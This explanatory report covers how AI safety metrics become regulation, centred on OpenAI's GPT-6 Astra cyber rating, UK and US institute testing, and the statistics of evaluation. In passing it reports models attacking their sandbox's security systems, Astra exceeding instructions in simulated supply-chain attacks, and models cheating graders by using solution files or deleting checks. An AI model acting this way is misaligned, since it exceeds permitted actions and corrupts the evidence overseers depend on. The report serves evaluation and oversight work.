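# How AI safety metrics become regulation: standards, thresholds and oversight

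## What metrics, standards and oversight are, and who makes them

AI safety metrics are numbers that describe an AI model or how a company built it, such as how much computation the training took, how often the model completes a simulated cyberattack, or what share of dangerous requests it refuses. Researchers use them to compare models. Companies and governments also use them to set rules for when a developer may release a model and what precautions it must take first.

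OpenAI faced such a decision in the summer of 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra, which it suspected could help an attacker break into well-protected computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must write code that exploits a known software flaw. OpenAI weighed this and other evidence against a cut-off in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level. It delayed parts of the development and the release while it strengthened its safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) explains, and had planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. Three months later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own test, in which Astra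 broke into a simulated company network in all 11 runs that finished. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute said that its results supported OpenAI's rating.

The path from a worry to a rule has five steps:

1. Define the concern: say which harm is at issue and what a model would have to be able to do, or be inclined to do, to bring it about.
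2. Measure it: build or choose a test and obtain a score.
3. Agree on the method, so that different people who test the same model get results they can compare.
4. Attach a consequence: decide what the developer must do, or stop doing, when the score passes some value.
5. Check the result: have someone other than the developer examine the claim.

Real cases seldom run through these in order, and one organisation often does several of them. OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, set the cut-off and decided what should follow. There is more back and forth when governments are involved. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) describes a "ladder of concreteness" that leads from aims and principles through regulation to standards, with more technical detail at each rung. Its example is a legal limit on training computation. Technical experts propose which computation should count.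 Policymakers then look at how many models each proposal would cover, decide they want only a handful, and ask the experts to raise the limit.

The definition of the "Critical" level contains no number. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. A perfect score on ExploitBench establishes neither ability, because that benchmark gives the model a known flaw. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also had experts direct the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown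 flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. People at OpenAI then considered the scores and these attacks together and judged, without using a formula, that they amounted to "Critical".

### The vocabulary

A metric is a defined quantity together with a procedure for obtaining it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An evaluation is any structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour, including a benchmark. All three appear in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The benchmark was again ExploitBench, the metric was the success rate, which the institutes gave with 95% confidence intervals (a range that allows for chance), and the evaluation was the whole exercise. OpenAI's expert-led work on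 the browser was an evaluation without a benchmark, so another laboratory could not easily compare its own results with OpenAI's.

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls it "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts standards by purpose into five types: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces and networking. Most of the early work on AI standards covered terminology, then risk management. Work on measurement and product testing, which bear most directly on safety metrics, lagged behind.

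Standards are usually voluntary until a law or a regulator refers to them. A regulation is a binding requirement from a public authority, with penalties or other legal effects for ignoring it. The European Union links the two through harmonised standards, which companies may follow to show that they comply with a law. AI companies' safety policies fit neither category well. The Preparedness Framework is not a regulation, and no standards body agreed it, but OpenAI held Astra back under it.

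Oversight means checking whether a developer's claims are true and whether it has met its obligations. According to Bucknall, an outside checker needs independence, expertise, access to the model and the tools to test it, and enough information to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer says it is.

One test can be used in all of these roles. ExploitBench is a benchmark. If ISO published instructions for running it, those instructions would be a standard. If a legislature barred companies from releasing models that scored above 80%, that score would be a regulatory threshold, and an agency that reran the test on a company's model would be exercising oversight. The tasks would be the same in each case, so any flaws in them would remain.

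### Inputs, capabilities, behaviour and process

Input measures describe what went into a model. The most important is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Lawmakers care about it only as a proxy for capability, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models.

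Capability measures describe what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it, so testers often switch off its safeguards. AISI did this when it tested Astra on a simulated network called Zero Energy, and warned in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168. Capability scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the tasks. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on its own test of attacks against real software and hardware, and in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* it reported success on 63% of the easy challenges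 (up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 39% of the hard ones and none of those it ranks as elite.

Behaviour measures describe what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Astra has more dangerous capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved more safely in these OpenAI tests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

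In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI described simulated exercises, run before the release, in which Astra went beyond its instructions and carried out attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Both organisations wanted to know whether the model would stay within its task, but their results point in opposite directions. This does not necessarily mean that either made a mistake, because a rate of misbehaviour applies to a particular set of situations, and the two organisations had built different ones.

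Process measures describe the developer, such as whether it tested the model before its own staff used it, whether it monitors the model in use, and whether it publishes what it finds. Many of these measures are yes-or-no questions, but researchers also turn them into scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a group at Stanford, grades developers on how much they disclose. Bucknall quotes averages of 89% for information about capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for effects on the world. The last figure may be a little unfair because, as Bucknall points out, companies may have no good way of assessing those effects. Because the index grades only disclosure, a company can score well by fully describing weak precautions.

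### Who does the measuring

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the models, the computers and most of the test results, and they write the safety policies for their own releases. Independent evaluators work alongside them, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long software tasks, and Irregular, which focuses on hacking.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and supports the writing of standards, but it is not a regulator. In July 2026 it opened a platform for evaluating AI models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and is the industry's main contact in government. NIST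 says that agreements with developers allow CAISI to evaluate models before their public release.

An executive order of June 2026 gave the intelligence services a role too. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers to show it these models up to 30 days before first giving them to trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The objection is fair, and secrecy makes it harder to answer. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official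 says* (2026) reports that when the administration settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests in August, an official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had already raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

The UK's institute, AISI, is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, resembles these institutes in its technical work but also supervises companies under a binding law, the AI Act.

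International standards come mainly from ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. In their joint committee on AI, SC 42, national delegations have equal votes. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards for the AI Act. AI standards also come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose participants are disproportionately American, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* identifies slowness as a central weakness of the ISO and IEC process. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they may start sooner. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but the models solved it the first time the institute tried them.

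### From safety to security and measurement

The government institutes are new. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted in November 2023, and by August 2024 the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada also had institutes. At the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

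Within little more than a year, the word "safety" had disappeared from the names of the British and American institutes and of the network. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change". The same announcement gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate, and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, saw the government turning towards defence and national security. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied in effect that security had been the focus from the start.

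The American change came in June 2025, with sharper language. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", help industry write voluntary standards, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Testing and guidance remained among its tasks, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted at the time. NIST was still using the name CAISI in late July 2026, but its page for the centre now reads Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

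Both institutes kept testing models after they were renamed, and AISI's work on Astra is more demanding than anything it published under its old name. The new names matter less than the change in what governments ask the institutes to measure. Hacking and weapons remain, but the British government has dropped bias, and the American emphasis on "demonstrable" risks favours harms that a tester can show in a laboratory.

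The network followed in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator. Since then the members have worked mostly on agreeing on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they published a list of practices for automated evaluations that they had provisionally agreed on, along with the questions still open.

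They presented their first full guidance, written for third-party evaluators, in Seoul in July. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define an evaluation's aim and choose benchmarks to suit it, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability, and what records to keep. The French institute added that evaluators short of time and money should find out, before testing anything, what decision the result will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what the decision-maker does next.

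## How a safety concern becomes a score

In an imaginary country, a regulator worries that chatbots will help people make poisonous gas. It allows a chatbot on the market only if fewer than 5% of its answers to dangerous requests are unsafe. A testing company sends 200 such requests to a new chatbot and finds six unsafe answers, or 3%, so the chatbot seems to pass. But the testers had to make many choices to get that number, and with other reasonable choices the same chatbot could have failed.

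Two documents from 2026 give advice on these choices. One is NIST's draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

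The other document, *Best Practice*, is guidance for third-party evaluators that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released in July. It builds on NIST's draft, and its scope is narrow. It excludes AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own), attempts to break through a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need expert knowledge, studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and open-world evaluations. It also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. The guidance would not cover the poison gas test, because it excludes even automated tests of whether a model refuses a request, but much of its advice still applies to such a test. AISI expects the network's members to turn to agents next.

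AI 800-2 still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. NIST closed the comment period on 31 March, the network's July guidance cites the January draft, and no final version has surfaced. NIST has since issued two more drafts. The first, which it describes in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is a four-stage method with which organisations can build assessments for their own uses of AI. Comments on it closed in October. The second is about "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, as it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses where it used to write "AI".)

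### From a worry to 200 prompts

To test the risk that someone will use a chatbot to make poisonous gas, testers need a narrower concept that they can observe without waiting for the harm to happen. The network calls this a "measurement construct" and advises testers to define it precisely before the test, list what it leaves out, and measure its components separately.

The poison gas worry has at least two parts: whether the chatbot knows the chemistry, and whether it will share what it knows. A test that counts only unsafe answers gives the same score to a chatbot that knows no chemistry and one that knows a great deal but always refuses, even though the second becomes dangerous as soon as someone finds a way around its refusals. Governments want tests for this sort of worry. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with NIST's centre. FedScoop's *Scale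 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its purpose as helping government agencies determine the risks of AI models in chemistry.

The testers then choose a behaviour to stand for the concept. They might count an answer as unsafe if it names a toxic gas, if it gives steps and quantities, or only if a chemist confirms that the steps would work. Perhaps 20 of the 200 answers name a gas, six give steps and quantities, and one gives steps that would work. The unsafe rate is then 10%, 3% or 0.5%, so the choice of definition determines whether the result meets the regulator's 5% limit.

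The behaviour should also reflect only the concept, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends. If testers throw out answers that break a required format, they are partly measuring how well the chatbot follows formatting instructions. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) reports that audits have found many flaws of this kind in tests for agents.

The testers then need prompts, which they can write themselves, ask chemists to write, or take from an existing benchmark. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of blunt requests and 9% of requests disguised as homework. With 150 blunt prompts and 50 disguised ones, the testers should expect six unsafe answers, or 3%. With 50 blunt prompts and 150 disguised ones, they should expect 14, or 7%. The same chatbot passes the first test and fails the second. Neither mix is obviously wrong, since the first may be closer to what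 ordinary users type and the second is closer to what a determined attacker would try.

The main choice in designing a test of ability is how hard to make the tasks. A test is no use for comparing models if none of them can do it, or if every good model gets nearly everything right, in which case evaluators call it "saturated". Steunebrink argues that domain experts should write or specify the tasks and set their difficulty at the limit of what current models can do. The network recommends varied tasks, so that a quirk shared by many tasks does not decide the result. It also recommends testing people on the same tasks when the purpose is to compare AI with the alternatives, because otherwise it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is good or bad.

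### Test conditions

The same model can give very different answers to the same prompt, depending on how the testers run it. The network lists many settings that they should record:

- **Safeguards.** Testers who want to know what the public can get out of the chatbot leave on the filters that block some requests. Those who are measuring its abilities turn them off, as AISI did with Astra.
- **Reasoning effort.** Many models can spend more or less computation thinking before they answer. More effort generally improves performance, but it costs more.
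- **Randomness.** Models normally choose their words partly at random. Testers can turn this down to zero, but some variation remains, for example because of the way a provider processes requests in batches.
- **Provider.** Several companies may offer the same model, and some run a compressed version or let it read less text at a time. A tester may unknowingly measure a weakened copy.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If each answer has an independent 3% chance of being unsafe, a user who asks ten times has a 26% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Researchers use "pass@k" for the rate at which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It may be a better measure than the average when an attacker can keep trying. Measured over ten attempts, the chatbot would fail the 5% rule.

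Testers measuring ability usually also need to work out how to get the best work from a model. They try different instructions and settings and keep whatever works, a process called capability elicitation. If they do too little of it, they underestimate the model, but they can also overestimate it by adjusting the instructions until they suit the particular questions on the test. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. Testers look closely at two to five questions, use another 70–80% to try out settings, and save the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb. The network counts mixing up the groups among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

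Elicitation makes comparison harder. Two models may need different instructions to do their best, so giving both the same instructions can put one at a disadvantage. The network says testers should always grade models in the same way, but may prompt them differently to find out what each can do. That seems right, but the result then depends on how hard the testers worked on prompting each model, and a company has more reason to work hard on its own model than on a competitor's.

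Published results often leave out the test conditions, so when two papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, readers often cannot work out why. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) grades twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully they describe their tests. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did all the grading alone and in one pass, so the exact averages deserve some caution, but checking whether a paper gives a cost figure takes little judgment.

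### Grading and adding up

Testers must now decide which of the 200 answers are unsafe. A simple program can do this for multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, testers increasingly use another language model as a judge, with a rubric that lists the criteria for each grade. They can then grade thousands of answers cheaply, but the judge makes mistakes, which matter most when unsafe answers are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would on average report six unsafe answers out of 200 for a chatbot that gave none. The network therefore advises testers to check the judge against human graders on a representative sample of answers, and to consider using several judges. It also warns that deciding to automate grading can lead testers to favour concepts that are easy for software to score.

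The grader also has to watch for cheating. A model may find the answers online, come across a solution file the testers left behind, or delete the part of a program that checks its work. Each can raise the score without the model doing the task. Testers can cut off internet access and read the records of what the model did, especially when a run fails or a result looks odd. In a large test, they may need another model to search the records, and they should also check its findings against those of human readers.

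The testers then combine the grades into a score. The simplest method is to divide the number of unsafe answers by the total, but this can hide differences between topics. If the 200 prompts cover four kinds of gas, with 50 prompts each, and all six unsafe answers concern the same gas, the unsafe rate is 3% overall but 12% for that gas. This method also counts a vague hint the same as a complete recipe. The network suggests average scores for typical use and worst-case scores for assessing risk. Steunebrink would like benchmarks to produce results that help explain a failure, in addition to an average.

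### How far to trust 3%

The testers sent the chatbot 200 prompts out of the millions that people might send. With a different 200, they might have found three or eleven unsafe answers. A confidence interval shows how much the result could reflect chance. If testers ran many such tests and calculated a 95% interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for rare events. Let *p* be the observed rate, *n* the number of prompts, and *z* a number that depends on the confidence level, which is 1.96 for 95%. For each possible true rate, Wilson's method checks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. The interval contains all the true rates that pass this check. Its two ends are:

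(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For six unsafe answers out of 200, *p* is 0.03 and *n* is 200. The formula gives a middle value of 3.9% and a margin of 2.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The regulator's limit of 5% is inside this interval, so the test does not establish that the chatbot complies, although the score is well below the limit. If the testers find 60 unsafe answers to 2,000 different prompts, the rate is still 3%, but the interval shrinks to between 2.3% and 3.8%. The whole interval is then below 5%, which is enough to establish compliance, at least for requests like those in the test.

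| Unsafe answers | Prompts | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Whole interval below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% | No |
| 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% | Yes |
| 15 | 500 | 3% | 1.8% to 4.9% | Yes |
| 60 | 2,000 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.8% | Yes |

A more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.6% to 5.4% for the first test. It is unreliable when the testers find no unsafe answers. For 200 safe answers out of 200, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that an unsafe answer is impossible, while Wilson's formula gives 0% to 1.9%.

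The test of 200 prompts does not show that the chatbot breaks the rule either, since most of the interval is below 5%. The outcome therefore depends on whether the developer must show that the chatbot is safe enough or the regulator must show that it is too dangerous, because neither can do so with this test. A rule that only says "less than 5%" does not specify who has the burden of proof.

Judging chatbots by the score alone, without the interval, would be simpler but would pass many that should fail. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 6% has about a 23% chance of scoring below 5% on a test of 200 prompts. If its developer can take the test three times with new prompts and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 55%. One protection is preregistration, in which the testers agree on a written plan before they start. The network considers this best practice.

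More prompts cost more, and the network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money. Its advice on elicitation leaves small tests with even fewer prompts for the final score. Testers who set aside 30% of their 200 prompts for that score have only 60 to use. If the chatbot answers two of those unsafely, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 11.4%, which is too wide to be of much use to the regulator.

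### The questions on the test and others like them

The testers might try to save money by sending the same 200 prompts ten times each to get 2,000 answers. Suppose the chatbot always fails on the same six prompts and answers the other 194 safely. The testers count 60 unsafe answers out of 2,000, and Wilson's formula gives 2.3% to 3.8% again. But this interval is wrong for the regulator's purpose, because the repeats add information only about those 200 prompts. The original range of 1.4% to 6.4% still applies to prompts in general.

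*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in final form as NIST AI 800-3, formalises this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in a particular benchmark, and generalised accuracy as its performance on all the questions that the benchmark could have included. If safe answers count as correct, the chatbot's benchmark accuracy is 97%, with very little uncertainty, while its generalised accuracy could be anywhere between about 93.6% and 98.6%. The regulator needs generalised accuracy because the public will use prompts other than the 200 on the test.

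NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the testers cannot be confident that it would do better on similar ones. The usual method, which treats every question as a single random draw, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide because they include uncertainty from sampling the questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

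Keller and colleagues also recommend a tool that statisticians in other fields have long used, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

log(chance of a correct answer ÷ chance of a wrong answer) = ability − difficulty

If an AI model's ability is 1.5 and a question's difficulty is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance of a correct answer is about 73%. A difficulty of 2.5 would lower the chance to about 27%. "Mixed" means that the statistician treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population of questions, whose difficulties vary around an average. Once the GLMM has estimated how much they vary, the statistician can work out how the AI model should perform across the whole population.

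Keller and colleagues used a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) to analyse the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The GLMM generally gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. It also gave information that an average cannot, such as that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, were especially difficult for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. Perhaps different things are hard for people and for models, or perhaps the labels were wrong.

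The approach can also separate two reasons why results vary: some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. A set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

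These advantages depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, though a GLMM offers some ways to check them. A GLMM also cannot make up for badly chosen prompts. If the poison gas test contains mostly blunt requests, the GLMM will estimate how the chatbot responds to other blunt requests, and the regulator will still know little about how it responds to disguised ones.

### Agents that do well on average

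Whether an AI fails on the same questions each time or at random matters more when it is an agent working without supervision. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 70% and always fails at the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of succeeding each time it tries any task. If someone picks a task at random and runs it five times, the first agent has a 70% chance of succeeding all five times, but the second has only a 17% chance. Their average scores don't show this difference. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second might fail at any task.

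A group of researchers made this argument to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They support the draft's structure but object that benchmark evaluations focus almost entirely on ability. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective and divide it into four parts, which they took from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

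- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with technical faults, changes in its surroundings and differently worded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do, and whether it stays within the limits that people set for it.

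The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Agents often handled technical faults well but had trouble when the same request was reworded. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. Today's strongest models are also newer than any they tested, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. The objection to averages does not depend on the size of that gap, as the two imaginary agents show.

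Errors in a benchmark can distort reliability scores. The researchers found mistakes in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. After the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. Measuring reliability also adds expense, since running each task five times costs about five times as much as running it once. NIST's draft presents the number of attempts as a choice between cost and certainty, whereas the Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The group has the better case for agents that can spend money or delete files, because an average from single runs cannot show whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task.

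### When the model has already seen the test

All these calculations assume that the test questions are new to the model, but often they may not be. Developers train language models on text from the internet, where researchers publish many benchmarks, sometimes with the answers. If the training data includes a benchmark, a problem researchers call contamination, the model can reproduce answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident, and a score may rise even if the model has only seen questions in the same format.

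In a safety test, contamination can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the developer trained the chatbot to refuse the 200 prompts on the poison gas test, it may refuse all of them and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. A larger test drawn from the same published collection would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Testers can write new questions, as OpenAI did when it suspected that Astra had seen the answers to ExploitBench. They can also keep the questions secret, as NIST does in the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform it opened in July 2026. In this voluntary programme, organisations give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. NIST (2026) plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty and to expand the programme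 in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

AITE began with three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*. In all of them the model receives text and an image and replies in text:

| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variations in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
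| Recognising public safety emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Each metric involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. Mean squared error weights one large mistake more heavily than several small ones. A detection cost function gives separate weights to missed emergencies and false alarms, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fire. An average error rate counts every error equally. The three results cannot sensibly be combined into one overall score.

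None of the three tasks measures whether a model can help with a weapon, break into a computer or refuse a dangerous request. At launch, NIST had results for only one model, an open one from autumn 2025 that it lists as "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, though NIST hopes some generalisation will become possible as the collection grows.

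Secret questions also make a test harder to check. The network advises evaluators to read a benchmark's questions before relying on it, and outsiders cannot do that if NIST keeps the questions private. The Princeton researchers found the errors in τ-bench because they could inspect the test. With a secret test, the public depends on the organisation that runs it to find such mistakes.

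## Why regulators and developers favour measures that can be checked

Regulators and many developers still like percentages, even though the poison gas test showed how many choices go into a single one. The main alternative is to rely on the judgement of informed people, as OpenAI did when it decided that Astra was "Critical". People outside the company could disagree with that judgement but could not repeat it, whereas AISI could run its own attacks on a simulated network and count how many succeeded.

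### What a number makes easier

An outsider can check a number, at least in principle. Mathematics is the ideal case. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems with proofs that a computer can check. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that anyone can download these proofs and verify them in minutes. A safety score is much harder to check, because the outsider needs the same model, tasks and settings, and perhaps a lot of computing time. Checking a proof also establishes that the theorem is true, whereas a tester who reproduces a developer's 3% unsafe rate still does not know that the chatbot is safe.

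Companies also have reason to favour numerical rules, because they want to know in advance whether they are breaking the law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of a principle a legislature might adopt, that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure". A company cannot be sure what that means until a regulator or court decides. If the law instead applies above a certain amount of training compute, the company can calculate whether it will apply before training begins. How much certainty the company gains depends on how fully the rule describes the calculation or test, as the imaginary regulator's 5% limit showed.

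Better measurement can also make a rule easier to meet. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, calls for more precise and repeatable measurements, partly because uncertainty forces developers to leave large safety margins. Suppose the poison gas regulator requires the whole 95% Wilson interval to lie below 5%. A chatbot can then give at most three unsafe answers on a test of 200 prompts, or 1.5%, but up to 80 on a test of 2,000 prompts, or 4%.

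Numbers also limit what officials can do. An official who can block any model that seems unsafe could favour one company or punish another. That is harder if the official must apply a published cut-off to a published test. But whoever chooses the test and the cut-off can still use that choice to favour or punish companies. For example, the classified threshold for "covered frontier models" does little to restrain the NSA's director, who sets it.

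A common test lets buyers and governments compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. A saturated test is less useful for this. Once every strong model can break into Zero Energy, for example, AISI can compare only their speed and cost.

Finally, measures that can be checked help rivals make agreements. Two companies that promise each other to be careful cannot tell whether the other is keeping its word, but they can check a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain score, provided that each lets the other, or someone they both trust, run the test. Proposals to slow AI development by a shared measure rest on the same idea. Song and colleagues name risk thresholds and some methods of verification as areas where competitors may find it in their own interest to cooperate, much as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. The comparison is limited because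 a company can hide a model that it uses only on its own computers more easily than an airline can hide a crash, and a model that nobody submits cannot be tested.

### Distrust and the spread of numbers

All these arguments treat numbers as a useful tool. The historian Theodore Porter asked when people start to insist on them, first in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), which restates the book's argument. Porter thinks social scientists and officials quantify things as much to be like accountants as to be like physicists, which is the usual explanation. He argues that experts who know and trust one another can rely on shared skill and judgement. When they have to defend their decisions to suspicious outsiders, they turn to explicit rules and calculation, which Porter calls a "technology of distance".

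Tax is his simplest example. If a government just asked people to pay their fair share, they would all find reasons to pay less. A panel of wise experts might set each person's bill more fairly than the tax code does, but taxpayers would soon suspect the panel of abusing its power. So governments write detailed rules, accountants look for loopholes, and governments write more rules to close them.

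Porter also discusses the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed it to build flood-control projects only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined its calculations closely. But electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, made the Corps explain its interest rates, sampling methods and freight forecasts.

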